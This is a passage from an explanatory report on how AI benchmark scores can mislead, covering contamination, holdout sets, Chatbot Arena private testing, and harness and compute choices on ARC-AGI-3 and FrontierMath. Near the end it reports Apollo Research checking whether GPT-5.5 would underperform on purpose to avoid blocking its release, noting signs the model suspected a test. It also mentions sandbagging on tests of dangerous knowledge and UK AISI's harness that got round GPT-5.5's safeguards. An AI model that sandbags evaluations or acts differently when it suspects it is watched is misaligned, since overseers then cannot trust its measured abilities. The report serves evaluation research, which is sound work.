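On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI correctly concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". But the most likely explanation for this pattern is that the 20 held-out problems are easier. If so, the comparison could have hidden a real advantage for OpenAI's models on the other 28. The three results also come from the same 48 problems, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent checks would be.

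The gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction that early access would produce, but Epoch AI found that it was not statistically significant. The formula above gives the same result, with a standard error of about 7.5 points. The data are consistent with anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage, so they don't show whether OpenAI benefited from early access. These comparisons also predate the June 2026 corrections, and faulty problems add noise.

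A better check would be to give the same two groups of problems to models from Anthropic or Google, which have seen neither group. If those models also scored 30 points higher on the held-out part of Tier 4, the difference would come from the problems. If they didn't, the held-out set would be worth examining more closely.

Even a large, well-matched holdout set can fail to reveal training targeted at a benchmark's topics. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, including the 53 whose solutions Epoch withholds. If it trained a model specifically on the topics in those statements, scores on the held-out problems and the rest would rise together, and no gap would appear. Tier 4's holdout is stronger in this respect because OpenAI has never received the held-out problems, but training on topics they share with the other problems would still raise both scores.

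### SecureBio's protections

SecureBio keeps a holdout set for its biology tests, along with several other safeguards. It shares the hidden tasks with nobody outside and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. This can reveal manipulation that raises or lowers scores. A developer that wanted a reassuring result on a test of dangerous knowledge might train its model to refuse or fail the questions it had seen, and the model would then do suspiciously better on the hidden ones.

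Small question sets make score gaps hard to distinguish from chance in biology, as they do in mathematics. If SecureBio hid a quarter of World Class Bio's 96 questions, a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 68% would have to show a gap of about 22 percentage points between the hidden questions and the rest before anyone could rule out chance.

SecureBio also withholds solutions and scoring information, even for private tests whose questions developers may see. This makes memorising the answers harder, but a company with strong models and expert staff can still work out many of them and study the topics.

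Developers receive only overall scores, so they can't identify and work on the questions their model failed. However, a developer that can get the test run often enough can still choose between versions of a model using overall scores alone. Reporting only overall scores also prevents readers from reweighting the results themselves.

SecureBio puts canary strings in its test files. These are unusual sequences of characters that appear nowhere else, so finding one on a public website means that the file has leaked. Developers can also search their training data for the strings and remove any document that contains one. But people often copy a question without the string, and the filtering only works if developers run the search. An unintentional error in the official solutions can sometimes reveal a leak too, since a model that gives exactly the same wrong answer has quite possibly seen it.

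SecureBio's contracts forbid developers to train on any part of its tests. A written ban is better than the verbal agreement for FrontierMath, because a company that broke it would risk legal trouble if an employee came forward. But outsiders can rarely see training data, and a ban on training doesn't by itself stop a developer from using the questions to compare models. SecureBio says its procedures would withstand harmful misuse even if a company broke the terms, and it may refuse a test if the protections seem too weak.

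Even so, a model must receive a question to answer it. An evaluator testing a closed model normally sends the questions to the developer's own computers, where the developer could in principle record them. Evaluators can avoid this with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, through a separate hosting company for data security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let evaluators do this with their leading models.

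### Contamination of public tests

Contracts and access rules are mostly irrelevant for a benchmark that anyone can download. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, and test questions are collected with it, whether or not anyone intends this.

This remains a problem with recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A base model has completed the first and largest stage of training but has not yet been taught to follow instructions. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Researchers who build on public base models may also inherit the contamination, even if they have never used the test themselves.

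It is harder to say how much contamination inflates scores. Reddy M (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. Contamination raised scores by an estimated 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category, which is enough to reorder closely matched models. Philosophy had the highest rate, at 66.7%, but 513 questions across 57 subjects is nine per subject, so that figure probably means six of nine questions. The check relied on matching text, which is weaker evidence than a model reciting the answer, and the six models it covered, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

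Another method is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% for some model families, including Mistral's, on a private counterpart of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Part of any such fall could come from the new questions being slightly harder. The paper proposes publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. Until someone shows that this works at the scale of a frontier model's training, private and new questions look safer.

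### Fresh and unsolved questions

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians solved in their own research but never published. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the organisers ran four AI systems themselves in the second round, and that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Such problems are hard to contaminate before the test, but they are scarce. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, and testing another system requires more expert work.

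Questions that nobody has solved offer even better protection. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Anyone can read the questions, but there were no solutions for OpenAI or anyone else to see first. A computer program checks each proof, so the evaluator doesn't need an answer key either. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, which is good evidence that it can do something new. The four other models Epoch tested solved none, so the benchmark can't rank them against each other.

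Even when a problem has no published solution, the ideas a model uses to solve it may not be new. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum, from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques, which mathematicians often do too. On the original FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that provided a shortcut. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Epoch allows models to look things up, so this was legitimate, but the result is weaker evidence of the model's own reasoning than the author intended.

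Once someone publishes a solution to an unsolved problem, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI therefore plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare models only on those that remain. As AI systems solve more of the 68 problems, fewer will be left for a fair comparison.

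## Private testing and selective publication on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its users every day, so contamination is less of a problem there than on a fixed benchmark. But a developer can still get a misleading score by testing many times in private and publishing only the best result, a practice called selective disclosure.

### How votes become scores

The Arena began in 2023 as a project by researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By April 2025 the Arena had collected about 3 million votes, and AI companies were advertising their places on its leaderboard.

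Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that the probability of model *i* beating model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*))

The Arena looks for the strengths that make the votes it actually received most probable, then converts each one into a score:

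Score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

A 100-point lead means that the stronger model should win about 64% of votes between the two, and a 20-point lead means about 53%.

The method can compare two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them and the kind of prompt stays roughly the same over time. It also assumes unbiased sampling, which means the votes behind a model's score are representative of how it performs. A developer that enters ten versions and publishes only the highest score violates this assumption, even if every voter is honest.

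### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) reported that this was happening. The paper combined records of 2 million battles, the Arena's term for its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

The Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them with a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the competing models who they were. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

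Asking a model who made it is not a very reliable way to identify its developer. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Anyone can build on Meta's downloadable Llama models, so a model that gives its name as Llama may not be Meta's. Two private entries from Nvidia, for example, gave their name as "Llama Nemotron". The researchers resolved these cases, but they attributed seven of Meta's 27 entries on the basis of just 18 replies in total. If all seven belonged to someone else, Meta would still have had 20 variants. The organisers' reply to the paper didn't dispute the count.

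Meta then published one entry, which took second place. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that this entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The organisers added the downloadable version to the Arena separately. So the second-place score, even if accurate, was for a different version from the one people could download.

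The researchers also found large differences in how often models appeared. On its busiest day, the most-used model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for the most-used model from Reka, a small startup. These figures come from small samples (OpenAI's peak, for example, was 34 of 100 battles on one day). Using each company's highest daily figure also exaggerates the rates a little, as picking the best of several scores does, but luck can't plausibly explain a tenfold gap.

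Extra battles make a model's Bradley-Terry score more precise and give its developer more user prompts, but they don't raise the score by themselves. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

To see whether this data was useful, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with an AI model as the judge. The win rate against a Llama model of similar size rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, didn't improve. Old prompts probably help partly because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared word for word the following month.

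Finally, the researchers counted 205 models that the organisers had silently withdrawn by reducing their battles almost to zero, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models. The 205 seems too high, because the paper's breakdown by licence type implies that it includes about 38 models on the official list. That leaves about 167 withdrawn without notice, still more than three times the official number. Most of the 167 were open models, while nearly all the officially retired ones were proprietary.

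Retiring a model can distort the ranking if users' prompts change afterwards, because the model keeps a score based on the earlier mix of prompts. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order of the others. But the researchers gave those models very uneven abilities (one beat another 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on the other), so the simulation shows that the problem can happen, but not how large it is on the Arena.

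Eight of the paper's 13 authors, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and explained that the study began after Cohere noticed its model appearing less often than its rivals' models. Cohere would gain from limits on private testing by larger companies. That is a good reason to check the calculations, particularly the most disputed one, which estimates how much a developer gains by publishing its best score.

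### How much the best of N gains

Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model. Each copy's score is the model's true score plus luck, because different people vote on different prompts. If each copy has probability F(*x*) of scoring below *x*, and the copies' luck is independent, then all N score below *x* with probability F(*x*)^N. This is smaller than F(*x*) whenever F(*x*) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the highest score tends to be higher than a typical one.

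If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain from publishing the highest score is

gain = σ × *c*(N), where *c*(N) is the average maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

For two copies, *c* is 0.56. For 27, it is 2.00.

The researchers tested this on the Arena itself in March 2025 by entering two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were the same model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ is 21 divided by 1.96, or about 10.7 points, which is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for roughly 1,000 votes. With 3,000 votes, σ would fall to about 6.3.

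| Identical copies entered | Average gain, about 1,000 votes each | Average gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 16 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 21 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 24 points | 14 points |

A developer with 27 identical entries would therefore gain about 21 points from luck alone. A 21-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it could move a model up several places, since four models ranked within the 17-point gap between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B.

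Real variants differ from one another, and a second experiment tested two different versions of a larger Cohere model. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is a little too large for chance to explain easily, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

When the variants' true scores differ, the developer gains more from selecting the top scorer, but most of the gain reflects a better model. In one of the researchers' own examples, the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would finish about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points would reflect voters' actual preference for that model, and only about four would be luck.

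The winning variant's score may be nearly accurate, but private testing still gives the developer an advantage, because it found that variant by trying 27 candidates on the same people who decide the ranking. A rival with one entry has to guess which of its candidates those voters will prefer. The ranking therefore partly measures how many attempts each company had, and a buyer whose needs differ from those of Arena voters may not benefit from the extra attempts.

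The paper also reports two simulated gains that can't both be right. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for testing ten variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier simulation. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, so neither is a measurement of the Arena. Neither figure appears in Singh and colleagues' conference slides or in the abstract of the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. That abstract keeps the finding about 27 private variants but attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

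### What the organisers got right and wrong

Arena, as the organisers now call themselves, published a reply disputing six of the paper's claims.

They objected most strongly to the 100-point gain, and they were right that it was far too high. They calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 for the same case because it uses an approximation that overstates the average maximum.

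The organisers added that this gain disappears as new people vote, but it does so only gradually if the old votes still count. If the luckiest of 27 identical copies started 21 points too high after about 1,000 votes, it would still be about seven points too high on average after another 2,000. A developer gets much of its publicity in the days after a launch, when the error is largest.

They also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. The calculation with different variants supports the first claim. But the argument doesn't address the complaint that some companies had many more attempts than others, and it is weak when a company publishes a score for a model it doesn't release to the public, as Meta did.

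The organisers replied that the scores of the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B were within the margins of error and so weren't meaningfully different. This is true, since the gap of 17 points is close to the standard deviation of about 15 that chance alone would produce. But a developer that publishes the higher of the two scores is taking advantage of this kind of chance difference, so the reply doesn't contradict the paper.

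The organisers denied favouring large companies. They said any developer could enter as many private variants as their capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. However, Cohere's researchers had learned about private testing only after contacting the organisers in November 2024 about how rarely their model appeared. No academic lab took part, perhaps because they hadn't heard of private testing either, although academic labs also have fewer models to test.

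On whether the policy was secret, the organisers pointed to rules published on 1 March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the Arena. Those rules covered models that weren't yet on the leaderboard. But in the same reply the organisers promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, so the earlier version presumably didn't.

Another dispute was mostly about definitions. The organisers rejected a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the Arena and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models such as Llama separately, at 29.7%. The two shares add up to 38.6%, close to the organisers' figure.

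The organisers also said that the training experiment didn't show a gain on the Arena, because it measured win rate on ArenaHard, which has fixed prompts and no human voters. They were right that doubling the win rate on ArenaHard doesn't imply an equal gain on the Arena. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that figure comes from ordinary models, and the correlation may be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps on the Arena, but it doesn't measure by how much.

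The organisers explained that they show the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice also sends the most data to companies that are already ahead.

### The rules now

Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The organisers adopted neither proposal.

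LMArena, as Arena was then called, did make other changes. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* states openly that all developers may test multiple variants before release. It also introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025, which addresses much of the complaint about silent withdrawals. Arena's rules (Arena, 2026), last updated on 30 April, keep both provisions. They also require every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80% of battles.

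The organisers had also promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark its new model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company now marks the score of any previously tested model as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes. The new policy covers more models but no longer commits the company to a specific number of votes.

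LMArena still gives developers the results for their unreleased models privately, then removes those models from the Arena. Under one version of its rules, it also ended a test early if the developer withdrew the model. Developers can therefore still disclose results selectively, and LMArena now acknowledges this in its rules. Someone who sees a high score can't tell whether the developer tested one model or thirty to get it.

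Arena presents private testing as a service to the public. It says that AI companies always test many variations of their models behind closed doors, and that its website lets ordinary users influence which ones move forward. In another post, it praised private testing for helping models "optimize for millions of real people's preferences". This makes sense as product research, but the same votes also produce the ranking, so a developer can practise on the people who will later judge its models.

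### A company that ranks its customers

In April 2025, the month the paper appeared, the Arena's founders turned it into a company, according to The Next Web (2026). The following month it raised $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm (CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*). It raised another $150 million in January 2026. Later that year it raised $200 million in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, which valued the company at $3.1 billion (UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*).

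LMArena's revenue comes from companies that want their models tested. It launched a paid service called AI Evaluations in September 2025, and in a January 2026 announcement it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with (LMArena, 2026). *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) also lists Microsoft as a customer. Annualized sales were $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026.

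The company that runs Chatbot Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from developers whose models it ranks. Requiring developers to publish every private result would be unpopular with the firms most likely to pay for testing. But customers pay partly because people trust the leaderboard, so the company also has a commercial reason to protect its reputation.

The company can't easily influence individual votes, since the public casts them without knowing which model is which. It has more control over the decisions that Singh and colleagues examined, such as how often each model appears, when to retire it and when its score stops being preliminary. None of the evidence shows that these decisions have favored paying customers. To test for this, an outsider would need a list of customers and their sign-up dates to compare with the battle records.

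Paid testing might also give customers data that helps them train their models for the Arena. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that AI Evaluations includes samples of the underlying user feedback so that customers can check the results. How much these samples would help with training depends on how large they are and what the contracts allow.

According to UA.News, the company has since added an "alignment" category that ranks models on unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have completed a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth and Claude Fable ninth. This ranking alone can't show that the company favours OpenAI, which is a customer, because OpenAI's models may behave better on these measures. But if developers can also test private variants in this category, they could select the one that looks best-behaved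 to the Arena's users, which may not be the safest.

### Selective disclosure on other tests

A developer can also try many variants on a fixed benchmark, often without anyone else knowing. Since outsiders can't count these hidden variants, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing.

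The size of the correction depends on how similar the variants are, because variants that tend to fail the same questions gain less from luck. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same correction as five to 19 independent ones.

They applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had made no hidden attempts. Of the other three, the lead of the third-placed model would stop being convincing if its developer had privately tried three variants. Hidden attempts therefore matter mainly for the few leads that look solid, since most of the others are unconvincing anyway. These results are not evidence that developers on that leaderboard hid anything.

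There is less evidence on whether developers choose which benchmarks to report based on how well their models do. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter attributes the difference to changes OpenAI made to the test, which he thinks were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless. This case involves favourable test conditions rather than hiding an unfavourable result.

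Choosing which benchmarks to report could mislead readers even if every number is correct. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten. If each company reports only the ten its model won, both launch pages will show the company's own model ahead on every benchmark listed. OpenAI has at least once reported a result that favored a competitor, when it introduced GDPval with results that ranked a rival first.

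Outsiders would need to know every benchmark a developer ran before a launch to find out how common the practice is. Without that list, they could compare successive launch pages to see whether benchmarks tend to disappear when the developer's new model falls behind on them. This evidence would only be suggestive, because developers also drop benchmarks that have become too easy.

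## Test conditions set by an interested party

A developer that publishes every result can still gain from how a test is run. The same model on the same tasks can score very differently depending on its harness, the number of attempts, the amount of computing power, the prompt and the version under test. Whoever sets these conditions can favour one side, often just by putting more effort into tuning its own system than its rival's.

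### Two harnesses, two winners

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Each level's score is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared and capped at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore earns 25%.

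ARC Prize runs the games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward notes it writes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that each developer built for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense long conversations (compaction).

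| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives all of these scores except Fable's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table. That table doesn't label the harness, but 97.7% is too high to be Fable's Standard score. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable on the Standard harness, which would still put it first.

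Fable beats Astra by 11 points when both use the Standard harness, and Astra beats Fable by two when both use adapters. Comparing genuine scores across the two setups gives much bigger leads. Astra leads by 19 points when only Astra has an adapter, and Fable leads by 27 when only Fable has one.

Something similar happened in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. A widely repeated comparison set its score of 99.9% with the adapter against the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had published this comparison, and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's own table lists 99.95% and 7.78% in the same column, although ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label the harness for each result.

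The harness affected scores more than the model's reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best Standard score at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Some of the smaller differences between settings look like luck. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort, and ARC Prize runs each setting once instead of averaging several runs. With the adapter, "high" effort (99.9%) scored slightly above "max" (98.6%). According to The Next Web, OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the published one gave 99.99%. Reporting the best of six settings added only about a point here because every adapter score was near the ceiling, but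 it could add much more on a harder test.

Comparisons with people also depend on the test conditions. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but the people had no scratch pad, and ARC Prize took the median only from those who finished the level. In March, The Decoder had described a tougher baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players.

### Who sets ARC Prize's conditions

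ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs in November 2025. According to AI Engineer, its contributions by August 2026 included $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea, the company of ARC Prize's co-founders. ARC Prize's policy bars donors from influencing tests or delaying results. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab, such as shares or a pending job, must stay out of decisions about that lab. An academic panel reviews the methods but not each result. xAI's donation doesn't seem to have helped its results much, since Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September.

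The choice of harness shows the pressure more clearly. In summer 2026, OpenAI responded to Sol's score of 7.8% by running the model itself with retained reasoning and compaction. It reported 38.3%, which was higher than the 30.2% Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the Standard harness. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standardised approach, and that the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked useful features. By September, ARC Prize was publishing adapter scores next to Standard ones.

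So a developer disliked the conditions and published a better score under its own, and the benchmark soon adopted much the same conditions as a second official test. That doesn't make the change wrong, since customers can use these features and Google's and Anthropic's models seem to have gained from them too. But a small developer would probably have had more trouble getting a similar complaint considered.

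ARC Prize also hasn't kept to its own spending limit. Its policy caps each run on the hidden games used for ranking at $10,000, yet all 12 published Astra runs cost more than $17,000. Neither the policy nor the Astra report explains the exception. The exception would matter a good deal if ARC Prize stopped other developers' models at the limit.

### The two o3 scores

When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath and it scored about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had announced the previous December. At least three conditions may have changed between the two tests.

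Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. That difference can't explain the whole drop. The released model solved 10% of the 290 problems, or 29, and even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have solved only 16% of that set.

The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 on an earlier benchmark in December, said the released version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

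The difference in computing probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI had said in December that o3 needed aggressive computing settings to pass 25%, and its chart also showed a lower score close to what Epoch later found. To separate the effect of computing from that of the change in model, someone would have to run the December version under Epoch's conditions. OpenAI didn't conceal the settings, but customers never got the combination of model and computing budget that produced the headline score.

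### Testing a rival's model

A developer's launch table usually shows rivals' scores next to its own. The developer's engineers know which prompts and tools suit their model, and they have a strong incentive to investigate when it does badly, but much less incentive to do the same for a competitor's model. If careful tuning would add five points to either of two equally good models, tuning only one gives it a five-point lead.

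OpenAI kept changing its launch table for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. At 78%, Fable 5.1 would have looked clearly worse than the older Fable 5, which had scored at least 87% in Epoch's tests. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model checkpoint, the harness and the run, but the score for Fable 5.1 first fell by 9.8 points.

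Not every change helped OpenAI. Two of Anthropic's scores on a medical benchmark rose. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on the hacking test ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%, using a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy. The higher score made Astra's improvement look smaller. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often move in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score. Readers could then tell a corrected mistake from a repeated test that happened to come out better. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves.

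Astra looked less impressive in independent tests than in the launch table. It scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, level with Opus 5 and Fable 5 and behind Fable 5.1, which scored 70. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, it scored the same as the model it replaced. OpenAI used different tests, so these results don't contradict its figures.

A better check is to repeat the developer's own benchmark under conditions set by someone else. OpenAI's score for Sol on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly five times ARC Prize's. When Alejandro Cuadron reran o1 on SWE-bench Verified, the result was also well below OpenAI's score. But these cases attracted attention because the scores differed, so they are weak evidence of the typical gap.

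In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. This mixed result is some evidence that Anthropic did not simply favour its own models.

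OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. A rule that penalises refusals would therefore favour OpenAI's models, while one that penalises only false answers would favour Anthropic's.

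### When a low score is the good result

In tests for dangerous abilities, poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI itself calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. It found that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, so an evaluator who left it out would get a lower, more reassuring score.

The number of attempts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

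1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If each attempt costs $50 and 2% succeed, a success costs $2,500 on average. A criminal might find that cheap, even though a 2% success rate sounds harmless. OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

Tests of safeguards need a determined attacker for the same reason. When UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex to build a custom harness that repeated the successful trick at every turn. Simpler prompting might not have shown how far the attack could go. OpenAI argues that evaluators should match the budget to a realistic attacker, since too large a budget exaggerates the danger. This is reasonable, but a developer has an interest in assuming that attackers have modest budgets.

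Better elicitation can't remove every doubt. Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether the model would deliberately fail. It still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison samples.

A low score can quickly become outdated. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release in July 2026. Within months, Nvidia had built a harness that let the model clear every level, and Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reported 99.95% with its own. These are the builders' own results, not official ARC Prize scores. Still, if ARC-AGI-3 had measured a dangerous ability, anyone who relied on the July score would have badly underestimated the model. An outside evaluator with only a few days before a release has little chance of finding such a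 harness, so it may need advice from the developer, which usually prefers a low score on tests of dangerous abilities.

### A common setup or each developer's best

The case for a common setup is that any difference in scores should then come from the models. It also stops people from building their own solutions into the harness. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score was presumably due mostly to the people who built the harness.

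An identical setup can affect models unequally. Moving from the adapter to the Standard harness lowered Fable's score by about 17 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Gemini's by 48. ARC Prize thinks a future human-level AI should manage with only its own notes. That is a legitimate thing to test, but it means the Standard ranking partly measures how well each model takes notes.

The choice of a shared harness can favour one developer. OpenAI suggests its own Codex command-line tool as an example of a common harness for coding tests. The software is open source, so rivals can inspect it, but OpenAI's models have probably had far more training with it. OpenAI's other suggestion, a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, seems fairer as long as no single developer chooses them.

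Letting each developer use its best setup comes closer to what customers get, since, as The Next Web notes, any programmer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter. It is also clearly better for measuring danger. In a ranking, however, it rewards money and engineering as well as the model. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that an outside team's harness around Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, at $30 a task. The best model without such a harness scored 37.6% at $2.20. Buyers would need to know both prices to decide whether the extra 16 points were worth the higher one.

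A fairer test would let each developer tune its own harness on public tasks, then have an outsider run the finished harnesses on hidden tasks with the same budget. A handmade solution like the one in the Duke test would fail on the hidden tasks, and no developer would be responsible for getting the best out of a rival's model. The evaluator could also run the common setup and publish both scores. This is expensive, though. ARC Prize's 12 Astra runs cost about $360,000 at retail prices. An evaluator that accepts computing credits from developers, as ARC Prize does, can afford such tests more easily than one that refuses them.

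## How human judges and referees are chosen

Software can count the moves in an ARC-AGI-3 game, but people still judge much of what frontier models produce, such as proofs and professional reports. Whoever organises the judging picks the judges, may pay them, and decides whether to tell them which work came from an AI. The organiser usually also decides what counts as correct and which disputed marks to review.

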